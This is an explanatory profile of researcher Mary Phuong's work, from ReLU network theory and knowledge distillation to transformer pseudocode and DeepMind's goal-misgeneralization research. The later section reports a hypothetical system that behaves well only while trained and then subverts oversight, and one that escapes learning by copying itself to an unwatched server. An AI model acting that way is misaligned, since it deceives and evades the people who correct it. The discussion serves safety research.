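# Mary Phuong's career from deep learning theory to AI safety research at Google DeepMind

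## Education and doctoral research at IST Austria, to 2021

Mary Phuong is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on severe risks from advanced AI. Her profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists her on the company's Frontier Safety Loss of Control team. She helps ensure that AI models running inside the company cannot cause severe harm, even if they pursue unintended aims. She is best known for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a paper on testing whether AI models can do seriously harmful things. She was its lead author and co-led the project, according to the description of her 2024 talk *DeepMind frontier safety*. Before joining DeepMind she was a theorist, and her doctorate was a mathematical study of why neural networks so often learn something sensible when their data would have let them learn almost anything.

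She came to that puzzle by way of statistics and finance. Phuong has a BSc in applied mathematics from Comenius University in Bratislava and a master's degree in quantitative finance from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, and she worked for a time in biostatistics and on the analysis of medical images. In September 2016 she joined the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria) in Klosterneuburg, where Christoph Lampert supervised her doctorate. During it she also did an internship at Microsoft Research Cambridge. The institute published her thesis on 30 May 2021. In it, Phuong (2021), in *Underspecification in deep learning*, brought together five papers. (The institute catalogues her under the surname Bui Thi Mai, and some later papers cite her that way.)

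Lampert is her only co-author on four of the five. According to the thesis, Phuong proposed the problem for each of the three theoretical papers, conceived the analysis, formulated and proved the theorems, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Lampert advised her on which paths to try, suggested related work and edited.

### The question behind the thesis

Machine learning systems learn from a collection of examples called the training data. In the most common setting, each example pairs an input with the right answer. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how far those outputs are from the right answers, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss.

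The real aim, though, is generalisation rather than a low loss. A model generalises when it gives good answers on inputs that were not in its training data. The standard theory, which Phuong adopts, assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. When they don't, as when a model trained on images from one hospital's scanner is given images from another's, there is a distribution shift, and the model's results in training are a weaker guide to how well it will do on the new inputs.

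If the training data consist of two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the functions y = x and y = x² both fit perfectly, but at x = 2 one gives 2 and the other gives 4. The data don't determine which is right. This is called underspecification, and it is normal for large networks. Classical statistics predicts that such networks will do poorly on new data, because the richer the set of available functions, the more of them fit the training data by luck and fail elsewhere. Yet deep networks often do well. The usual explanation is that the training method has an inductive bias, an implicit tendency to select some of the fitting functions over others. Phuong wanted to know what that bias is, and what to do when it doesn't help.

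Phuong distinguishes between the many functions that fit the same data and the many parameter settings that compute the same function. Only the choice of function can change a prediction. Before her work, it was unclear how much the parameters could vary without changing the function.

### Different parameters, same function

The networks are ReLU networks, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 3 and no bias contributes 3·ReLU(2x). Halving the incoming weight and doubling the outgoing one gives 6·ReLU(x), which is the same function. Both expressions equal 30 at x = 5 and 0 at x = −5. The scaling factor must be positive, because a negative one would change which inputs activate the unit. Swapping two units along with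 their weights and biases also leaves the output unchanged, since 6·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(1 − x) equals 4·ReLU(1 − x) + 6·ReLU(x).

Researchers already knew that swapping and positively rescaling units preserve the function a ReLU network computes. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) asked whether any other parameter changes do. Their theorem covers single-output networks whose layers never get wider from the input to the last hidden layer, and whose hidden layers each have at least two units (d₀ ≥ d₁ ≥ … ≥ d₍L−1₎ ≥ 2, where the d's are the layer widths). For every such architecture, there exists a network that swapping and positive rescaling can turn into any other "general" network of the same architecture that computes the same function on a bounded open region of inputs. "General" excludes degenerate cases, and almost all networks qualify.

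The theorem guarantees one such network per architecture, but it does not cover every network. Many have extra redundancy. For example, if a unit never switches on, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the output. The theorem does rule out a third trick that works on all networks, because such a trick would also have to work on the one Phuong and Lampert constructed.

The proof uses the geometry of a ReLU network's output, which is a surface of flat pieces with a fold wherever a unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit's fold runs straight across the input space, while a second-layer unit's fold bends where it meets a first-layer fold. These bends help show which layer each fold came from, but a later fold that meets no others looks just like a first-layer one. Phuong and Lampert solved this by constructing a network in which every first-layer fold starts a long chain of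 folds, each bending at the one before. Nothing can bend at a fold from the last hidden layer, so a fold with a long chain after it must come from early in the network. This identifies the first layer, whose folds determine its weights up to rescaling. The proof then removes that layer and repeats the argument on the rest of the network. This last step is why layers may not widen. When a narrow layer feeds a wider one, the outputs fill only a thin slice of the wider space, and the fold argument fails there.

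In the thesis Phuong conjectured that the theorem fails for more general architectures. That turned out to be wrong. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved a matching result for networks in which no layer is narrower than the input. Then Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved it for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. They also worked out how many independent directions of change such a network really has: the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit wastes one parameter on rescaling. (The toy unit above follows the same rule. It has two weights, but only their product, 6, matters.)

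How common these well-behaved networks are depends on the architecture. In experiments with random starting weights, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that the chance of having no extra redundancy falls towards zero as networks get deeper, and rises as the width and the number of inputs grow together. Grillo and Montúfar found whole regions of parameter settings where extra redundancy remains even though no unit is superfluous. If the architecture may vary, many more networks compute the same function. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) gave a full set of rules for when two non-degenerate ReLU networks compute the same function, by translating networks into formulas of a many-valued logic.

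The 2020 theorem is mostly preliminary to the thesis's main question. Phuong had expected much more redundancy, and she acknowledged that its link to generalisation was not obvious. She raised the possibility that exact coincidences are rare but near-coincidences, which the theorem does not address, are common.

### What training picks when many functions fit

In *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, a paper for the 2021 ICLR conference, Phuong and Lampert worked out in full which function a network learns for one easy kind of problem. The task is to sort inputs into two classes when the data are orthogonally separable. If each input is drawn as an arrow from the origin, this means that any two arrows from the same class are less than 90 degrees apart and any two from different classes are 90 degrees apart or more. In symbols, xᵢ·xⱼ > 0 when the labels agree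 and xᵢ·xⱼ ≤ 0 when they differ. This condition is much stricter than requiring some straight boundary between the classes, because it means that any single training example, taken as a direction, separates them.

The network has one hidden layer, no biases and starting weights close to zero, and training is an idealised gradient descent, which moves the parameters in infinitely small steps in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. There are further technical conditions on the data and the starting weights. As training goes on, each hidden unit, measured against the size of the whole weight matrix, either lines up with one of two directions or shrinks to nothing. The function that the network computes, suitably normalised, approaches

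u·ReLU(w₊·x) − z·ReLU(w₋·x),

where u and z are non-negative constants. The vector w₊ is the shortest one for which w·x is at least 1 on every positive example, and w₋ is its counterpart for the negative examples. These are the max-margin directions, which leave the most room between the boundary and the closest examples. So a network with thousands of hidden units ends up, in effect, with two. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵖ over the random start, where p is the number of hidden units. With 100 units, the chance of failure is below one in 10³⁰.

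Training has two phases. Earlier work by Maennel and colleagues had described the first. While the weights are tiny, units change direction easily, and those that don't switch off permanently move into one of a few regions, each with its own set of examples that activate the unit. Phuong showed that orthogonally separable data produce exactly two such regions, one for each class, and that a unit that enters one never leaves. In the second phase, the network behaves like two separate linear networks, for which other theorists had already proved convergence to the max-margin direction.

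The experiments relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. Phuong trained a network of 100 hidden units on 500 artificial examples in 20 dimensions, using ordinary finite steps. The first layer's weights collapsed onto two directions, and most units had a correlation above 0.9 with the direction the theorem predicts. A four-layer network behaved similarly, although the theorem does not cover that case.

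Results on real images matched the theorem less closely. She trained a network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The first fully connected layer had perhaps five or ten dominant directions instead of two, and its units formed roughly three clusters. The network's internal representations became orthogonally separable at that layer's output during training, but the theorem would need this at the layer's input.

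The theorem is of little use as a description of practical networks because its condition on the data is so demanding. Its value is that it follows a nonlinear network through training from start to finish and identifies the function the network learns, which earlier work had managed mainly for linear models. Other theorists have since used the data condition. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) applies it to neural collapse, the tendency of a network's internal representations of a class to bunch together late in training, and includes a remark on the missing bias terms. Adding a bias amounts to adding 1 to every product xᵢ·xⱼ, so the condition can still hold if the input vectors are long enough, but it fails if any two inputs from different classes are at exactly 90 degrees.

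### When the built-in preference is not enough

Phuong's earliest paper in the thesis, *The Mutual Autoencoder* (2018), addresses a case where the default preference is harmful. It concerns variational autoencoders, which learn to summarise each input in a short code and to produce data from such codes. If the part that produces the data is powerful enough, it can model the data well while ignoring the code, which makes the code useless. The paper's method fixes in advance how much information the code must carry and penalises any departure from that amount. On short sentences from film reviews, higher targets gave more faithful reconstructions. The work came from her Microsoft internship. Sebastian Nowozin proposed the problem and conceived the method, and Phuong implemented it, found its shortcomings and developed it further.

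Another remedy is to train on more informative data, as in knowledge distillation, where one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). These outputs serve as soft labels, which give the teacher's degree of confidence, say 0.93, instead of an ordinary label's 0 or 1. Practitioners had found that students learn faster and more reliably this way, even when the teacher had learned from the same data, but there was hardly any theory to explain why.

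In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (ICML 2019), Phuong and Lampert studied the simplest case, in which teacher and student are both linear. The teacher computes a weighted sum of the d numbers in the input and squashes it into a value between 0 and 1, called a soft label. The squashing is reversible, so each soft label reveals the exact weighted sum, whereas a 0-or-1 label would reveal only which side of the boundary the input lies on. Each weighted sum gives one equation in the teacher's d unknown weights, and d such equations almost always have exactly one solution. Phuong and Lampert proved that gradient descent finds it, so the student matches the teacher perfectly after d examples.

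With fewer than d examples, the student ends up with the best approximation to the teacher's weights that the training inputs allow. For n examples, the expected rate of disagreement with the teacher is at most

p(β) + p(π/2 − β)ⁿ

for any angle β between 0 and π/2. Here p(θ) is the probability that a random input makes an angle of θ or more with the teacher's weight vector (or with its opposite). The term p(β) is the chance of drawing a hard test case, close to the boundary. The other term is the chance that none of the n training examples was well aligned with the teacher. If there is a clear gap between the classes, one can choose β so that p(β) is zero, and the bound shrinks exponentially. Suppose each training example has an 80 per cent chance of being badly aligned. After 20 examples the bound is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. Standard bounds usually tell you nothing at all when there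 are fewer examples than dimensions.

An experiment showed that the inductive bias matters here as well. Using 100 images of 0s and 1s, each with 784 pixels, Phuong moved the student's weights away from the solution that gradient descent finds, in directions that did not affect the student's outputs on the training data. The training loss stayed at its minimum, but disagreement with the teacher increased.

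These results depend heavily on linearity. A linear function of d numbers has only d weights, so d exact outputs determine its value everywhere, even under distribution shift. A deep nonlinear student, however, can match its teacher on every training input and still differ elsewhere. The paper also covers "deep linear" networks, but these still compute linear functions, and their extra layers only make training more complicated. Phuong and Lampert hypothesised that similar properties hold in the nonlinear case and left the proof to others. The bound measures agreement with the teacher, so a student that perfectly copies a bad teacher has zero error by this measure.

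*Distillation-Based Training for Multi-Exit Architectures*, a more practical paper from the 2019 ICCV conference, applies soft labels to image classifiers that can stop early and give a rough answer when time is short. Phuong proposed the problem and conceived the method, which trains the early exits to imitate the last one. Lampert designed the experiments. With 150 training images per class from CIFAR100, the method raised the first exit's top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among its top five guesses) from 72.4 to 78.7 per cent. The gains shrank with more training data. On the full ImageNet dataset, the first exit's accuracy still rose by a percentage point, but the last exit's fell from 92.3 to 91.7 per cent.

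Phuong closed the thesis with a list of open problems and acknowledged how little the existing theory covered. She doubted that results on shallow, fully connected networks would carry over to the architectures used in practice, and she listed transformers, the design behind today's language models, among the next to understand. She thought it more promising to look for a method that would apply to any architecture, perhaps combining experiment and proof, than to work out the inductive bias of each new one separately. She wrote that there was little hope of rigorous guarantees on deep networks' performance or robustness without a solid understanding of what they learn.

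## The move to DeepMind and the transformer paper with Marcus Hutter, 2021 to 2022

Phuong joined DeepMind in London in 2022. The year comes from Lampert's list of former students on ISTA's *Research Group* page (ISTA is the institute's newer abbreviation), which gives no month. Her first paper from DeepMind, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* by Phuong and Hutter (2022), came out on 19 July 2022, a little over a year after her thesis, so she had probably started by the middle of the year. DeepMind was then a separate laboratory within Google, which had bought it in 2014. It became Google DeepMind in April 2023, when it merged with the Google Brain division, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*.

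Posts from later that year are the clearest sign of which team Phuong worked with. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), compiled by DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna under her forum name, gathers the team's posts on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Phuong co-wrote several of them, the earliest from August 2022. She may have been on the team from the start, but the posts only show that she was working with it by then.

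### DeepMind's alignment researchers

DeepMind has had a team on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, since 2016. In May 2022, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022) described the two main parts of this work. The Alignment Team looked for ways to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects and often relied on abstract arguments to judge whether an idea could work on far more capable systems, which was quick but gave less feedback from reality. The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer projects and worked mainly with large language models. It aimed to help people supervise systems whose mistakes they might not notice, for example by having two models argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge.

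Researchers on the Alignment Team had a lot of freedom to choose projects, but they had to convince their manager that a project would reduce existential risk and find enough colleagues to work on it. Two of the projects that Shah and Irving listed were about what a network learns when more than one solution fits its training data, which is close to the subject of Phuong's doctorate. One was about grokking, where a network fits its training data early on but only much later starts to do well on new data. The other was to build examples of systems that learn the wrong goal in training, which is the subject of a paper Phuong co-wrote that autumn.

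The two teams later became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. By early 2025, one branch of the team did alignment research and another, Frontier Safety, developed and applied the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Phuong's current team is in the Frontier Safety branch. Rohin Shah, who led the Alignment Team in Phuong's first year, was head of AGI Safety and Alignment in December 2025.

### The case for pseudocode

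Phuong's paper with Marcus Hutter is about the transformer, the language-model design that researchers at Google had introduced in 2017, rather than about safety. Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, is best known for AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal general-purpose agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but the definition is exact enough to prove theorems about. Hutter and Phuong wanted to define the transformer with similar precision.

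Phuong and Hutter complained that, five years and many variants after the first transformer, nobody seemed to have published pseudocode for any of them. Pseudocode describes an algorithm for human readers, giving every important step but omitting details that only a real program needs. Deep learning papers usually used diagrams and prose instead. As an example, they cited DeepMind's own paper on its Gopher language model, which is more than a hundred pages long but has only a few lines on the model's design.

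Most new models are arguably small variations on a standard one, and Phuong and Hutter accepted that a paper could describe such a model with a reference and a list of changes. They set three conditions: the list is precise, a precise description of the standard model exists somewhere, and the paper cites that description. They thought most papers failed at least one of these.

Phuong and Hutter also didn't think that publishing the source code solved the problem. One self-contained program for a GPT-style transformer has about 2,000 lines, while their pseudocode has fewer than 50, including training and text generation. Condensing code can also expose mistakes. In an earlier project on learning in biological neurons, Hutter and his colleagues reduced a program of over 1,000 lines to a 350-line toy version and then to 25 lines of pseudocode, and found implementation errors along the way.

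The paper has fifteen algorithms, covering the building blocks, three complete transformers, and the procedures for training and using them. By design, it has no experiments, no theorems, and no explanation of why transformers work so well. The training algorithms return a set of parameters. Many functions fit the training data, and the paper does not discuss which of them those parameters will compute. Phuong studied that question in her thesis.

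### How attention works

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector. At first, the vector for "pie" depends only on the word and its position. An operation called attention then mixes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "pie" in "apple pie" can reflect what kind of pie it is.

In the simplest version, which the paper calls "single-query attention", the network updates one token at a time. It computes a query q from that token's vector e by multiplying e by a matrix and adding a bias, q = W_q·e + b_q. It computes a key k and a value v for every token in the context the same way, using other matrices and biases. Training sets all the matrices and biases. The query and keys determine how much each token counts, and the values hold the information passed on.

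Suppose the context is "apple pie", with one token per word, and the network is updating "pie". Take the query to be q = (1, 0, 2, 1). To get a token's score, multiply the query and the key entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by √d, where d is the length of the query. Here d is 4, so the divisor is 2. The weights then come from the softmax function:

αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

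The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

| Token | Key k | q·k | q·k/√d | exp | Weight α | Value v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 1, 2, 2) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.88 | (10, 0) |
| pie | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.12 | (0, 10) |

The output is the weighted sum of the values, 0.88·(10, 0) + 0.12·(0, 10) = (8.8, 1.2). Most of it comes from "apple", because the key for "apple" matched the query better.

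Dividing by √d matters because sums with more terms tend to be larger. Without it, the scores in the example would be 6 and 2, and "apple" would get 98 per cent of the weight instead of 88. With queries hundreds of numbers long, one token would often get almost all the weight. Small changes to the parameters would then barely affect the weights, so there would be little information during training about how to adjust those parameters.

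The paper's wording shows why Phuong and Hutter preferred algorithms to prose. In their verbal summary, the query comes from the token "currently being predicted". In their algorithm for GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, the query comes from a token the model already has, and the output helps predict the next one. The query can't come from the next token because the model hasn't predicted it yet. A reader who had only the verbal summary could easily implement the model incorrectly.

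### From attention to a next-token predictor

A GPT-style model learns by predicting each token of a text from the ones before it. The whole text is available during training, so without a restriction the network could copy the answer. In "apple pie", for example, the correct prediction at the position of "apple" is "pie", and ordinary attention would let the network use "pie" to make that prediction.

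Masking prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get no weight. In the example, the output for "pie" stays at (8.8, 1.2), because both words are at or before its position. The output for "apple" is now (10, 0), the value of "apple", whatever word comes next. Masking also makes training efficient, because one pass through a text of 1,000 tokens gives 999 predictions, each made without access to the token being predicted.

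The complete GPT algorithm starts by adding two vectors for each token, one for the word and one for its position. Without the position vector, attention would ignore word order. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer runs several masked attention operations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their combined result to the existing vectors. A small neural network with one hidden layer, similar to the networks in Phuong's thesis, then processes each position separately, and the layer adds that result too. The original transformer uses ReLU units in this network, while GPT uses a smoother variant. Before both the attention step and the network, the algorithm rescales the numbers in each vector to control their size.

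Stacking layers lets information travel in stages. After the first layer, the vector for "pie" contains some information about apples. In the second layer, a later word's vector can get that information from "pie" without giving any weight to "apple". After the last layer, the algorithm multiplies each vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

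The training loss is the sum, over all positions, of −log of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. Gradient descent then adjusts all the matrices together.

The model writes text by computing probabilities for the next token, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the prompt and repeating. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06.

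With all this written down, other models can be described as short lists of changes, as Phuong and Hutter had argued they should be. GPT-3 is a larger GPT-2 with one line changed so that each token draws on only part of the context. Gopher has a simpler rescaling step and handles positions differently. BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in missing words, differs mainly in having no mask in its attention, since it needs the words on both sides of a gap.

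### Use, and what is missing for the models of 2026

The trade site Synced covered the paper within a week, in *DeepMind Paper Provides a Mathematically Precise Overview of Transformer Architectures and Algorithms* (2022). Programmers have used the paper as a template, as Phuong and Hutter hoped. One code repository, also named *Formal Algorithms For Transformers*, implements the first ten algorithms in PyTorch, with a file for each, and adds worked notebooks. A research group at Exeter includes the paper on its list of papers. These examples suggest that people learn from the paper, but they are not evidence that it achieved Phuong and Hutter's larger aim of setting a new standard for how researchers describe their models.

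The core of the GPT algorithm is still a good guide to how a language model turns text into predictions. But many large models now use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the small network in each layer with many alternatives and send each token through only a few of them. The paper has no algorithm for this and mentions sparse layers only in a closing list of practical tricks. Its text-generation procedure also recomputes the whole sequence for every new token, whereas working systems store and reuse the earlier keys and values.

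The bigger gap is in how models are trained and used. In the paper, a GPT-style model learns only by predicting the next token of existing texts. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, each answer is scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The paper has no algorithm for this, or for a model that works as an agent, calling other programs and acting on what they return. It mentions chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, only in the same list of tricks. Phuong and Hutter had themselves written that "sometimes the magic happens" in the procedures that surround a model, and had urged researchers to write these out as carefully as the model itself.

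## Goal misgeneralization and accounts of how AI could cause catastrophe, 2022

In October 2022 Phuong and six DeepMind colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper on a failure closely related to the subject of her thesis. Training can settle on a function that does the right thing in every training situation but fails to do so afterwards. The paper is about cases where the system does the wrong thing skilfully.

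Rohin Shah is the first of seven authors and Phuong the fourth. The others are Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato and Zachary Kenton. Krakovna had earlier compiled a public list of AI systems that exploited badly written objectives, and Shah had started a newsletter that summarised alignment research. The author list does not show who did which part of the work.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues had described the phenomenon before Shah's group did, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on a video game in which it runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They first called this an "objective robustness failure" and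 later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization", which Shah's group had coined.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

The more familiar source of unintended goals is specification gaming, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the mistake. A cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of dirt it picks up might tip out its bin and start again. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct in every training situation, and the agent misbehaves only in new ones. Goal misgeneralization also differs from incompetence. Falling into a pit would have shown that the agent in the coin game had lost its skills in the new situation, but it kept them and used them to get to the wrong place.

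Shah and his co-authors define capabilities and goals by behaviour. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can do the task well there after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. This definition makes no assumptions about the model's desires or internal representations.

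Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test. They compared two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes: one in which it is pursuing some reward, and one in which it is a "device" following a rule that nobody optimised for anything. A policy counts as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward in the new setting and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

holds on average. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over many possible rewards, and p_dev(τ) is the same for many possible devices. An agent that wanders into walls would normally fail this test. The answer depends on which rewards and devices one considers likely beforehand, and the calculation is feasible only in very small worlds.

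### The agent that followed the wrong partner

The main example came from another DeepMind project, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which aimed to build agents that learn by watching others. The agent has to cross a landscape with obstacles and visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it shares the landscape with an expert that knows the order, and it learns to follow the expert. It can also follow a human player and then repeat the route after the human has left.

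In training, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "go where your partner goes" lead to the same places and earn the same reward. The reward therefore can't determine which of the two the agent learns, even though it is exactly the reward the designers wanted.

To separate the two, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent followed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes the result as "significant negative reward", whereas moving at random would have earned 0 or 1. That comparison is the best evidence in the example, because an agent that had stopped working would have done better. This agent did so badly because it was good at following. It kept following even though, as Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, it could observe that it was losing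 reward.

### Needless questions from a language model

The second example uses DeepMind's Gopher model and involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted Gopher with ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each one, the model asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then gives the answer. These dialogues serve as the training data.

Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?" The intended goal was to evaluate the expression, asking for the values of any unknowns. Gopher's behaviour fitted the slightly different goal of asking a question first and then evaluating the expression.

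This is weaker evidence than the spheres. All ten dialogues contain questions, so a person who saw only those dialogues might also conclude that asking a question was part of the format. The example still shows that the problem can occur in any kind of learning system.

### A deceptive system and the proposed remedies

Shah and colleagues then imagined two far more capable systems. A1 does what its designers intend. A2 has some other goal but is intelligent enough to know that its designers would penalise it for pursuing that goal openly, so during training it behaves just as A1 does. Feedback that rewards only intended behaviour gives both the same score, so training could produce either. If it produced A2, the system would try to subvert human oversight once it had the chance.

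The argument shows that correct feedback alone does not rule out A2. It does not estimate how likely A2 is, which depends on the training method's inductive bias. Shah and colleagues called for research on how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice.

*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests more varied training data as one remedy. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. They let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

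Designers can add the right variety only if they know which situations separate the intended goal from the alternatives. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores a way to find such situations automatically. Regret is the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so rare levels on which the agent does badly have little effect. Minimax regret training aims to minimise the largest gap, which gives those levels more weight. The experiments also measured how well the agents pursued the wrong goal, to check that low scores did not come from incompetence. In one game, a mouse could reach at most three locked chests, so carrying more than three keys was a sign that it was collecting keys for their own sake.

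It is not clear that any of this would work on A2, which behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being trained. For such systems, Shah's group put more hope in interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, and in recursive evaluation, in which AI systems help people judge the behaviour of other AI systems. They also suggested research on inductive biases, the subject of Phuong's doctorate, and on models that stay uncertain about their goal.

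The companion post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* explains why feedback may fail to make a system safe even if the system never stops learning. In one example, an agent that was still learning chopped down trees as fast as it could until none were left, although it would have received more reward by letting some regrow. The trees eventually came back and the agent recovered, but a small change to the environment would have made the loss permanent. A more capable system could stop the learning, for example by running a copy of itself on a server where nobody is training it.

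### Whether "goal" explains anything

A sceptic could say that goal misgeneralization is just a more dramatic name for ordinary failure under distribution shift. Image classifiers have long relied on misleading clues, such as grass in photographs of cows, and nobody says that they have the goal of finding grass. The behavioural definition is open to this objection because almost any consistent behaviour can be described as doing some task well. Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. An agent that runs to the end of a level might have the goal of moving right or of reaching the wall there, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to decide in favour of moving right.

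Shah set out a standard for such words in the title of a post in Vika's collection, *Definitions of "objective" should be Probable and Predictive*. On that view, saying that a system has a goal is useful if it helps predict what the system will do in untried situations. "The agent follows its partner" modestly meets the standard because it helps predict what will happen with an anti-expert, whereas "the agent fails under distribution shift" helps predict only that something will go wrong.

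Brown and Young (2026) tested the idea much more thoroughly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24. Training had not rewarded a consistent choice between the two objects.

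Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices with the formula

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If two objects have equal scores, the agent should choose each half the time. If A's score is higher by 2, it should choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores identified the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. So 24 scores account for most of an agent's choices across 276 pairs, which is a good reason to describe these agents as having preferences.

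But agents valued particular features rather than just the last object they had learned to reach, and features from the first round of training kept some of their value after the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So knowing that an agent will pursue some goal competently is not enough to tell which goal it will pursue, though Brown and Young had some success with a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

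### From small examples to advanced systems

It is less clear what the maze and sphere examples imply about systems that could cause a catastrophe. In the comments on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers explained that they had found the sphere-following agent without trying to produce it, but had designed several of the other examples. In a game with monsters, shields and apples, they wanted the agent to learn to value shields too much. It learned to run away from the monsters instead, so they made the monsters faster. Many other ideas never worked. They had hoped that a language model used to summarising news would invent facts when it summarised abstract essays. It sometimes did, but the behaviour looked more like general confusion than like a goal. The published examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does.

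The researchers also found real systems hard to classify. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would give advice on robbing a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralization, but OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first. If they would have rated the robbery advice highly, the feedback was at fault and this was specification gaming. InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed.

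Later experiments have used language models, though still under artificial conditions. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Each question was labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the reverse. At first the model picked each character about half the time. After the researchers rewarded correct answers on A questions only, it acted as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label.

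A variant of the experiment comes closer to the competent pursuit of another goal than refusing to answer, which hardly qualifies. The characters gave the letter after the correct one, so they would say B when the answer was A. A model has to know the right answer to do this reliably. Again, training on one set of questions worsened performance on the other. In another version, the questions were labelled by year. Training on those marked 2025 left the model underperforming on those marked 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 questions did not improve performance on the 2027 ones, which is another way continued training can fail to help.

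Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these tendencies into the model, and say that natural failures may look quite different. Their experiments show how reward can change a model that already contains several ways of behaving. They don't establish whether ordinary training would produce an Alice and a Bob. Similarly, a theoretical result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralization, but not how often this would happen.

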